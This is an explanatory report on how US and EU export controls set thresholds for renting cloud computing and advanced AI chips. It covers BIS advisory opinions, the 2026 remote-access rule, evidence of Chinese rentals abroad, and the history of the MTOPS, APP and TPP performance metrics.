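# Setting Thresholds for Restricting Access to Cloud Computing and Advanced Chips

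## Why renting a computer is a problem for export law

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. They cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) from buyers in China and some other countries. In November 2026 it extended them to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from those countries.

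Rules like these usually need a threshold, meaning a level of some measured quantity above which a legal duty or restriction applies. The quantity might be the speed of a chip or the computing capacity that one customer rents. Setting the level is difficult even for hardware that is physically shipped, and it is more difficult for rented computing because the customer may be on a different continent from the machine and never receive any hardware.

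### What a customer rents

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network connections that keep them running. In an AI data centre, graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips do most of the computing. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images. They suit AI because they can do many simple calculations at once, and the mathematics of AI consists mostly of such calculations.

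An AI model is a very large set of numbers. *Training* produces those numbers. A program feeds the model examples, measures how wrong its output is, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, joined by fast connections, for weeks or months. *Running* a model (also called inference) means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the work of training, but serving millions of users can require just as many chips. The same chips can usually do both jobs, so a regulator who knows only what hardware a customer has rented does not know whether the customer is training a model or running one.

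Cloud computing means renting computing capacity or software over a network instead of owning the machines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the usual reference, *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), which lists five characteristics. Customers can obtain capacity without dealing with the provider's staff. They reach it over a network from ordinary devices. The provider pools its machines among many customers, capacity grows and shrinks quickly with demand, and the system meters each customer's use.

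Pooling and metering matter most for export control, and they have opposite effects on it. With pooling, the customer generally does not know which machine is doing the work, though it may be able to choose the country or data centre. The provider may also find it hard to work out afterwards which machine was used. Metering gives the provider a running record of how much each customer consumes, typically because it bills by use. A rule based on how much computing a customer uses can therefore rely on existing records, which may not be available for a rule based on which machine was used.

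Mell and Grance also sorted cloud services into layers, according to how much the customer controls:

- **Infrastructure as a service (IaaS).** The customer rents processors, storage and networks and runs any program it likes on them, including its own operating system.
- **Platform as a service.** The provider looks after the machines and the operating system. The customer supplies an application, using programming tools that the provider supports.
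- **Software as a service.** The customer uses a finished program, such as e-mail in a web browser, and can change at most a few settings.

Providers now also sell access to AI models hosted on their machines. The customer sends in a question or a document and receives the model's answer. The 2011 definition predates this service, but hosted models fit its software layer fairly well, since that layer includes programs that customers reach through a browser or from other programs. They fit less well when the provider lets customers retrain the model on their own data.

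A customer with several thousand connected GPUs at the infrastructure layer can train its own model and download a copy, and the provider may never learn what the machines were computing. A customer of a hosted model receives answers while the model stays with the provider, which could in principle read every request. A rule that treats both services as "cloud" will be too strict for hosted models or too loose for infrastructure.

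### How export control works

American export controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As the law firm Freshfields explained in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), the act authorises the President to control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of "items". A re-export sends an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it between parties inside a foreign country. Items are commodities, software and technology, where "technology" means only technical knowledge, such as plans or instructions. The President has delegated this power to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

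The EAR apply to everything inside the United States and to US-origin goods wherever they are, according to Latham & Watkins's *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). They also apply to some foreign goods that contain enough American parts or are made directly with American technology or software. An AI chip can therefore remain under US rules years after it arrives in a data centre in another country.

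An exporter first checks its item against a list published by BIS, which gives each sensitive item a number and a technical description. The most powerful AI chips come under number 3A090. The exporter then checks the destination, because the same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. The rules are usually strictest for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Several chip rules extend this treatment to Macau.

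The identity of the buyer, or end user, can matter as much as the place of delivery. For advanced chips, BIS looks at where a company has its headquarters. In May 2026 it confirmed that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence even when it operates outside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this requirement to November 2023. Some end uses, such as making missiles or chemical weapons, can also trigger a licence requirement for items that would otherwise need none.

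When an export requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, whose officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, following a published policy for each kind of case. BIS can change that policy without changing the list of controlled items. It did so in January 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some AI chips bound for China.

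These export rules all depend on an item moving or changing hands. Latham & Watkins point out that the definition of "export" dates from a time of physical shipments and machines on the customer's own premises. A company in Shanghai that rents GPUs in another country receives no chip, and if it brings its own programs, it receives no software either. It gets the results of calculations, which are usually its own data in a new form.

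### What BIS decided about the cloud

In October 2008, BIS received a letter asking how the EAR applied to "grid and cloud computing", then a young business. The letter described customers who stored data or ran programs on other people's machines over the internet, and providers who could not see what those programs did. BIS (2009) replied with a four-page advisory opinion, a formal answer to one set of facts. It held that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

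The letter also addressed who exports the results when a customer sends them abroad. Under the EAR, an exporter is a person in the United States who controls the sending and is a principal party to the transaction, which broadly means someone who primarily benefits from it. BIS reasoned that the customer gets that benefit, so the provider is not the exporter. But a customer outside the United States cannot be the exporter either, so in that case nobody meets the definition. Some practitioners were unconvinced. ExportLawBlog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) called the logic "a bit at odds" with normal concepts in the field.

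Another question concerned computers already abroad. License Exception APP let companies export certain computers without an individual licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. So the EAR did contain a limit on remote access in 2009. BIS held that the condition still applied in principle when the owner used such a computer in a cloud service, but not when a customer's job might run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which. Its reason was practical, since enforcing the condition across a whole pool would also affect machines that had never been subject to it. An operator could therefore avoid the condition by pooling its machines thoroughly enough.

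The opinion left several things under control:

- software that the provider sends to the customer, unless it is publicly available;
- manuals, instructions and consulting that are not public and that teach the customer how to use the service;
- any service by a US person who knows that it will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere;
- transactions that need a separate licence under the sanctions that the Treasury Department runs.

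The weapons provision is potentially broad because it covers services as well as goods, and "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. But BIS also told providers that they had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. A provider that need not ask this and cannot see what its customers run will seldom learn anything that would trigger the provision.

Two more opinions extended the same reasoning. The next, in January 2011, dealt with "deemed exports", a doctrine under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS concluded that a cloud provider needs no deemed export licence for foreign IT staff who can reach customers' controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications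 of Cloud Computing* (2011) observed that the first two opinions addressed few situations and put the burden of compliance on the user.

In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS considered online shops where customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS held that this is not an export of software, although there may be an export of technology. The case involved encryption software that a company would have needed a licence to send to certain foreign governments. Under the opinion, officials of those governments could use it on an American server without a licence. A commentator in the National Law Review warned that the distinction is less clear than it looks, because some cloud platforms load software into the memory of the user's computer in the background to make the service faster, and that is a transmission.

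BIS treated some access to controlled knowledge as an export, but not access to controlled processing power. Under a 2016 amendment described by Latham & Watkins, a company may store unclassified controlled technology on foreign servers without exporting it, as long as the data is encrypted end to end and not deliberately stored in a D:5 country. The export happens later, when the company gives a foreign person the password or key.

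The BIS position is hard to fault as a reading of the law, which covers commodities, software and technology. An hour of processor time is none of these. The position also made sense in 2008, when the provider was selling general-purpose capacity. It became a problem in 2022, when BIS began to restrict exports of GPUs because of what their computing power can do. From then on, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy the chips but could generally rent them in a country where they were lawful. Freshfields recount that data centre operators in Southeast Asia and the Middle East built businesses on this difference. Members of Congress called it the "cloud loophole", and in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to give BIS authority over remote access.

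Renting chips is slightly less useful than owning them, which is a reason to treat the two differently. The data centre's owner can cut off a customer overnight, and the customer cannot take a chip apart or move it to a military laboratory. But a customer who has finished training a model can download it, and closing the account afterwards does not recover it.

BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips when the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. The requirement applies to the chips, so renting out capacity is still not an export in itself. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concluded that BIS had narrowed its old position without fully reversing it.

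### What a threshold is for

BIS set the threshold for "significant volume" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Without a threshold, the rule could have required a licence for any computing power that reaches a company from a listed country. A Chinese retailer running a small web shop on rented servers with controlled chips would then face the same requirement as a laboratory training a leading AI model. The threshold exempts small users and spares providers from having to investigate every customer.

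A numerical threshold also gives companies a test they can apply themselves. The weapons provision in the 2009 opinion depends on what a provider knew, which lawyers can dispute for years. An engineer with access to the provider's metering data can check whether a customer's capacity exceeds a given figure, once everyone agrees on how to count. A threshold also saves the regulator time, because its few licensing officers and investigators can concentrate on the handful of customers whose capacity could matter.

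However, the threshold is a proxy for something the regulator cares about but cannot measure directly, such as the ability to train a dangerous model. It will therefore cover some large projects that are harmless and miss some small ones that are harmful. A customer can also stay under the threshold by splitting an order between two providers, and the threshold becomes outdated as chips and methods improve.

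To draw such a line, a regulator must first decide whether the capability is sensitive enough to restrict, then what to measure, what threshold to set and how to revise it, and where in the law the restriction should apply. For rented capacity, the regulator must also decide how to count it, what providers and customers must disclose, how to verify those disclosures, and who writes the technical standards for counting and verification.

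## Deciding whether a computing capability is sensitive

American and European legal texts use different words for what makes a capability sensitive enough to restrict, but most of what they require comes down to four tests:

- Harm: does the capability contribute materially to a harm that the regulator can name?
- Availability: can the restricted party get the same thing from a source that the control does not reach?
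- Effect: would the control slow that party down?
- Cost: what would the controlling country and its companies lose?

Availability and effect overlap, since a control will hardly slow a buyer who can get the capability elsewhere. But the control may not affect a buyer with no other supplier either, if that buyer has little use for the capability or already owns enough of it.

### Harm, effect and cost in American law

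The Export Control Reform Act's *Statement of policy*, in the U.S. Code, allows the government to control items that "would make a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US national security. The word "significant" limits what qualifies, since almost any item would help a military a little. The statement permits controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary.

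Congress was more specific about new technologies. Section 1758 of the act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires a standing process in which several departments identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. These correspond to availability, cost and effect. When the Commerce Department sets the level of control, it must also consider the likely end uses and end users. It must generally require a licence for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo.

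Section 1758 deals with new technologies, so its tests apply to rented processor time only by analogy. It also does not specify how officials should weigh the factors they must consider, so they may impose a control even if they conclude that it would hurt American developers. If the State Department proposes that an international export control group list a technology, and the group has not done so after three years, the responsible agency may reconsider whether security justifies a control that the United States maintains alone.

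Licensing procedures must also assess what each proposed export would do to the US defence industrial base, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The January 2026 chip rule, in the Federal Register, addresses the related risk of a chip shortage at home. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume shipped for use in the United States, and the sales must not divert factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users. Officials can check for such a shortage against shipping records.

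Harm is harder to define. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, says that advanced AI models could help develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. It also lists cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". These harms need very different amounts of computing. Anyone can already download a model that writes fluent disinformation, but a model that finds new weaknesses in well-defended networks may need a very large cluster to train. Because the list is so long, nearly any large use of AI meets the harm test, and it is hard to tell later whether the control worked.

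### Whether the buyer can get it elsewhere

Export lawyers call the second test "foreign availability". Under the EAR, published online in the eCFR's *Title 15*, an item has foreign availability if the restricted country can in fact obtain it from a source outside US jurisdiction, in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Comparable quality covers function, technical approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

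For a "controlled country", a sufficient quantity is by definition the amount that meets the country's *military* needs. China's armed forces probably need far fewer AI chips than its commercial laboratories do. Chinese factories might therefore make enough chips to satisfy this definition while the laboratories remained very short of them, and a control aimed at the laboratories could still have a large effect.

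A finding of foreign availability does not automatically end a control. The President may keep the control on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to cut off the foreign supply.

These definitions are old. The list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Romania, all now NATO members, and the regulations cite a 1979 statute that Congress substantially repealed in 2018. The act that replaced it still requires a process for assessing whether comparable foreign items exist in sufficient quantity, and it states that controls by one country on widely available items are generally less effective.

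A related test concerns goods that are hard to control whoever makes them. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 107-10* explained a 2001 bill, never enacted, that would have exempted "mass-market" items from national security controls. Officials would have considered four criteria:

- whether producers make the item in large volume for many potential buyers;
- whether it sells widely through normal commercial channels;
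- whether ordinary commercial carriers can ship and deliver it;
- whether a buyer can use it for its normal purpose without substantial specialised service.

The committee quoted Representative Christopher Cox, who had led an inquiry into Chinese acquisition of American technology. Cox said that a Chinese intelligence service able to get into the computers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, could probably get into "a Radio Shack in Europe" too. The bill also added price to the foreign-availability test, because an overpriced foreign product is a poor substitute. It would have let the President set aside a finding of foreign availability, but generally for no more than 18 months. The committee reasoned that if other supplier countries had not agreed to controls by then, they probably never would, and that the product might be obsolete.

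Whether rented computing passes the mass-market test depends largely on its scale. A single GPU rented by the hour meets all four criteria, with delivery over a network in place of shipping. A cluster of several thousand connected GPUs reserved for months does not, because few providers can supply it, the parties negotiate the contract individually, and the customer usually needs engineering help to keep it running. Since the chips may be identical in both cases, this difference is a good argument for a threshold based on volume. US officials took a similar approach in the 1990s, when they used the mass market to find a lower bound for computer thresholds.

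### Two meanings of "critical"

The *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (October 2023) set out three criteria for choosing the most sensitive technologies. The first is whether a technology is "enabling and transformative", meaning it could bring large gains in performance or radical change to whole sectors. The second is the risk of civil and military fusion, which covers relevance to both sectors and uses that would undermine peace and security. The third is the risk that the technology will be misused to violate human rights, a criterion that section 1758 of the US Export Control Reform Act does not mention.

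From a list of ten areas, the Commission selected four for urgent assessment: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. It placed cloud computing under AI, next to high-performance computing and data analytics. The criteria are useful for sorting broad fields but could not support a restriction by themselves, because electricity, like cloud computing as a whole, is transformative and has military uses. The Commission left availability to a later assessment with the member states, which would examine supply chains, chokepoints and the EU's own position. It also stated that listing a technology did not prejudge any measure.

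The word "critical" in the recommendation's title can mean that a technology is dangerous in an adversary's hands, or that one's own economy would suffer without access to it. The Commission's economic security strategy includes both kinds of risk. Technology leakage is a risk of the first kind, while fragile supply chains and economic coercion are mainly risks of the second. The phrase "essential to the national security" in section 1758 is ambiguous in the same way.

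EU financial regulation illustrates the second meaning. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets three EU financial supervisors designate technology companies as critical to the financial sector and oversee them directly. They named the first 19 in November 2025. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). PwC Legal also lists Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom and the data centre operator Equinix.

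The European supervisors began with registers in which banks, insurers and other financial firms record their technology contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they then judged each provider's systemic importance, its role in supporting critical functions, and how easily customers could replace it. Providers had a right to respond before the final decision. Supervisors oversee how each provider designated as critical manages its risks, so that its services stay available.

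These criteria do not help with the first meaning. A data centre in Malaysia that rented ten thousand GPUs to one Chinese AI laboratory would fail every DORA criterion because no European bank depends on it, yet BIS is concerned about this kind of customer. Bloomberg meets the criteria, but cutting off foreign customers from its financial data would not slow a weapons programme.

Substitutability is part of both kinds of assessment, which makes them easy to confuse. A financial supervisor asks whether European banks could replace the provider and, if they could not, works to keep the service running. An export control agency asks whether the restricted party could replace it and, if not, has a reason to withhold the service.

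### How much computing Chinese firms rent abroad

There is good evidence that Chinese firms rent restricted chips abroad, but little evidence of how much they rent. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a US agency was mapping these rentals after the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for running models, but also asked about clusters for training them.

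On 12 November, a week before BIS's rule took effect, Reuters reported a rush to reserve capacity (published by AsiaOne as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). Three unnamed people familiar with the matter said that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in overseas capacity, and that smaller laboratories were considering approaching providers in Southeast Asia. The story gives no total. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had by then imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners, which suggests that Chinese customers were renting more than a small share.

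The best-known numbers instead describe chips that physically reached China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they draw. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. SemiAnalysis has long found that GPU-producing countries ship many more GPUs than it can locate in data centres outside China.

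The article also uses public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. Part of the explanation is innocent. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it went next, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese only in the Chinese figures. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. The article infers that many of these machines contain AI chips because units from Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far above the price of an ordinary server. Its estimate for 2026 is at least about $11 billion. The inference seems reasonable, but an average cannot show which chips were inside or whether each one needed a licence.

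Nanos and colleagues state that their trade figures exclude chips that companies in Malaysia own and rent out remotely. A criminal case that the Reuters story mentions does not cover remote rental either, because it is about diverted hardware. US prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and that a substantial portion went on to China. The defendants have not been convicted.

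The closest thing to a figure for rentals comes from SemiAnalysis's tracking of business deals. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. This suggests that the market is large, but the total doesn't measure the chips in use before the rule, and some of the money may relate to data centres not yet built.

The quality of Chinese models does not settle the matter either. In late 2026 the best of them are some months behind the best public American models, and the leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. The narrow gap could mean that the chip controls have failed, or that rented and smuggled chips have kept it narrow, in which case closing those routes would widen it.

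### The case for and against restricting rented computing

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for controlling computing power. People can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models. Computing hardware is easier to control because large clusters are easy to detect, owners can exclude users, capacity is measurable, and a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

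Chinese demand is also evidence of whether Chinese alternatives are available. Downing reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much, or to rush to reserve capacity abroad, if Chinese chips met their needs at a similar cost.

The supply of smuggled chips limits what a rental control can achieve. If 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips are already in China, a laboratory that loses its foreign cluster may be able to use some of them. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them overseas. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. That could change if the Remote Access Security Act, a House bill, becomes law.

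Critics also point out that some dangerous work needs little computing. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that narrow models with dangerous capabilities, such as specialised military AI, are a limit of their approach. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers will miss such models. Sastry and colleagues reply that computing controls should apply only at industrial scale and that small projects need other measures. This is a fair answer if the government justifies the control by harms that require large models, but it does not work for every item on BIS's list.

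The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the military. It also argues that there is no evidence military-linked firms would use foreign clouds for sensitive data, since no government would allow it. The second point is persuasive for secret data. The essay's argument also fits a case from October 2026, when a Chinese university with deep ties to the army bought restricted Nvidia chips, according to procurement records cited by Reuters.

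However, training a general model mostly requires data that is not secret. A civilian company could train one abroad and bring it home, and the army could then run it on its own machines with its own data. The case for control therefore depends on how easily the army can use civilian models. If the company publishes its model for anyone to download, the army needs no special relationship with the company, though it could equally download a model from somewhere else.

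Restrictions may also speed up the development of domestic substitutes. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, argued in 2019 that exports help American companies by funding their research and taking sales from foreign competitors. Similarly, when a Chinese laboratory rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it leaves one fewer customer for Huawei, which The Cairo Review describes as trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain within China.

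Supporters of the control can answer that the 2022 chip restrictions had already given China this incentive, and that factory capacity, rather than demand, limits China's chip supply. If Chinese factories already sell every AI chip they can make, new customers will not increase output next year. They may still attract investment that increases it in five years. In that case, the control slows China now but makes it a stronger competitor later. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much the next few years of AI development matter compared with later years.

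The last objection is cost. The Cairo Review estimates that American chip policy has cost companies in the United States, Europe and Asia hundreds of billions of dollars, and also cites China's retaliatory restrictions on rare earths and other minerals. The figure covers all the controls since 2022, and the essay does not show how it was calculated. The rental rule's share must be much smaller, but it falls heavily on a few countries. The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that banks have paused loans for related projects and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

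BIS has softened some of this. It reviews licence applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case, and companies based in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if they report to the agency. A data centre that loses a Chinese tenant can look for another tenant. But the exemption helps American operators more than local ones, so countries whose cooperation the United States needs to detect smuggling bear much of the remaining burden.

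### Three services compared

The four tests give different results for three services that might run in the same building. The first is a cluster of several thousand connected GPUs, rented for months to a company that trains its own models. The second is a recommender system, software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. BIS exempted such systems from the November rule. The third is access to a hosted American AI model. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above and on how each service works.

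| Test | Large training cluster | Recommender system | Access to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | High: the customer can train a model with military uses and download it | Low for weapons and hacking; less clear for disinformation | Depends on the model; the provider can refuse requests |
| Availability | Limited: Chinese and smuggled chips exist, but buyers pay heavily for more | Wide: weaker chips can do much of the work | Wide for ordinary tasks, narrow for what only the leading models can do |
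| Effect | Probably a delay, shorter if the smuggled stock is large | Worse or dearer online services, with little effect on weapons | Small, except for tasks beyond Chinese models |
| Cost | Large contracts, mostly lost by data centres abroad and their suppliers | Ordinary trade, lost for little security benefit | Revenue for American AI companies, and users who move to Chinese models |

The case for treating a computing capability as sensitive is strongest for large training clusters, although the size of the effect is uncertain. BIS's exemption for recommender systems makes sense for weapons, but less sense given the agency's concern about disinformation, since these systems determine what millions of people see. Whether a hosted model is sensitive depends on what it can do and how carefully the provider screens requests, and a regulator cannot learn either from the speed of the chips.

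## Choosing what to measure

To restrict large training clusters, a regulator needs a quantity that an exporter or a cloud provider can calculate. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a rating system for computer exports must be easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit, and it must produce a single number for each computer. Experience since then suggests that a manufacturer should also not be able to get under the threshold with a change that its customers hardly notice.

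No measure has yet met all of these requirements. Hardware speed is fairly easy to check, but it reveals little about what the buyer will do. Measures of use and of model capability are more directly related to harm, but nobody can apply them to a chip that hasn't been used yet.

### MTOPS and the problem of clusters

From 1991 to 2006, US computer controls relied on composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). European controls used the same three-step calculation, which the Official Journal of the European Communities (1996) printed in full.

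1. For each computing element (roughly, each arithmetic unit), find R, the number of operations it can complete in a microsecond.
2. Adjust for word length (WL), the number of bits in the numbers it works on: TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96). A 64-bit operation counts fully, a 32-bit operation counts as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as half.
3. Combine the elements, starting with the fastest: CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ.

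The coefficient C accounts for the time elements lose when they work together. It is 0.75 for elements that share memory. For elements that only exchange data over a link, it starts at 0.75 and drops in stages to 0.30 beyond the 256th element, and slow links can reduce it further.

Suppose a computer has four processors of 300 MTOPS each, all sharing memory. Its rating is 300 + 3 × 0.75 × 300 = 975 MTOPS, which is above the 710 MTOPS at which European controls began in 1996. If the same processors are in four separate machines connected over an office network, each machine has a rating of 300 and none needs a licence. Under a note to the formula, exporters were not to add up the ratings of machines linked by local networks or by software. Without that note, the desktop computers in any large enough office would have counted together as a supercomputer.

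The exclusion did little harm while networks were slow. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003) explained to Congress that linking commercial workstations into clusters was becoming common by the mid-1990s. New desktop computers in 2001 were rated between 2,000 and 6,000 MTOPS, and a congressional inquiry had already reported that Chinese users were combining lower-end machines to get more power. A buyer could assemble a powerful system from machines that each fell below the threshold.

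CTP also ranked machines badly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that cheap processors had gained instructions for handling sound and video, which perform many short operations at once. Counting these operations overstated the processors' scientific capability by up to a factor of two. The formula arguably also understated vector supercomputers, expensive machines that apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and were especially useful for weapons research. CTP had also become difficult to calculate. The calculation sometimes required confidential design details, and experts who had them could still disagree about the result.

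McLoughlin and Fergusson review several proposed replacements for MTOPS. Regulators could have counted processors, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. They could have restricted the switches and interface cards that connect a cluster, but critics replied that foreign suppliers sold these cheaply. They could have judged the quality of the buyer country's networks, but those networks could improve after the sale. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that no parameter was adequate and that the controls should end. Defenders of MTOPS answered that an imperfect benchmark was better than none.

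BIS also considered adding memory speed or the speed of connections between processors. It rejected all the alternatives because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. Two decades later, memory speed and connection speed became central to the argument about AI chips.

### Adjusted peak performance

The replacement came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (40 at the time) that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Adjusted peak performance (APP) counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. Floating-point numbers are stored in a form of scientific notation, which lets a computer handle very large and very small values. The formula is:

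APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is each processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other, because vector machines achieved a larger share of their theoretical peak on real work. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT). The control level was 0.75 WT. The licence threshold it replaced had been 190,000 MTOPS since 2002, according to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006).

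BIS's guide calculates the rating of an AMD Opteron processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and performs two operations per cycle. This equals 0.0052 trillion operations per second, which gives a rating of 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 processors of this speed has a rating of 6.39 WT, more than eight times the control level. A cluster of ordinary four-processor servers connected by Ethernet, the standard office network, has a rating of 0.00624 WT no matter how many servers it contains.

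So the new formula, APP, did not solve the cluster problem. BIS had largely given up on controlling clusters, citing Chinese systems built from ordinary parts that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. APP was meant to keep control of specialised machines that few companies could make. That was a reasonable use of limited enforcement, but only as long as specialised machines remained better than clusters for the work that mattered.

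AI did not follow that pattern. Large AI clusters typically connect their servers with Ethernet or the faster InfiniBand. Under BIS's guide, exporters need not add together the performance of servers connected by either one, so a cluster of ten thousand GPUs could have the same rating as a single server. APP also does not count the arithmetic that AI uses most. Simulating a nuclear explosion generally needs 64-bit precision because small rounding errors can accumulate over a long calculation, but training an AI model works well with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. A chip that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, even if it trains models very fast.

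APP remains in US rules for conventional computers. It suits weapons simulation, although simulation also requires data and programs from real nuclear tests, which few countries have. Neither APP nor CTP suits battlefield management systems. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that these systems collect data from many sources at once and depend more on moving data in and out than on arithmetic.

### TPP and performance density

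Total processing performance (TPP) measures the operation that dominates AI, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Engineers count this as two operations. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of these multiply-and-add steps the chip can theoretically perform per second, in trillions. The formula includes the "2" because data sheets usually count each step as two operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the data sheet speed by the bit length. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Manufacturers often advertise a doubled speed for data in which many values are zero, but the exporter must ignore that figure.

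Multiplying by bit length corrects the bias in CTP. A chip that halves the bit length can usually do about twice as many operations per second, so the product stays about the same. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and both give a TPP of 4,992.

TPP alone would leave a gap similar to the one that clusters opened in the 1990s, because a buyer could combine many small chips that are each below the threshold. BIS therefore added a second measure in October 2023:

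Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The calculation counts only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors. A small chip made with advanced methods has a low TPP but a high density, so a density limit can cover it.

Two paragraphs of entry 3A090 of the control list use these measures. Paragraph (a) covers the stronger chips, and paragraph (b) covers the weaker ones. Export Compliance Daily reported the levels for paragraph (b).

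| Paragraph | Covers a chip with | Or a chip with |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) presented the new entry as a simplification. One public commenter on the 2022 rule had complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand it. BIS disagreed but, after long discussions with its technical advisory committees, changed the text to make the calculation easier. It also added matching paragraphs to nine other entries on the control list, so that an equally fast chip is still controlled when it is part of another product, such as encryption equipment.

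The rule is more lenient towards chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, since a gaming card can have a high TPP. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D for China with about 11% fewer processing cores, which lowered the TPP to roughly 4,700, though players would hardly have noticed the difference.

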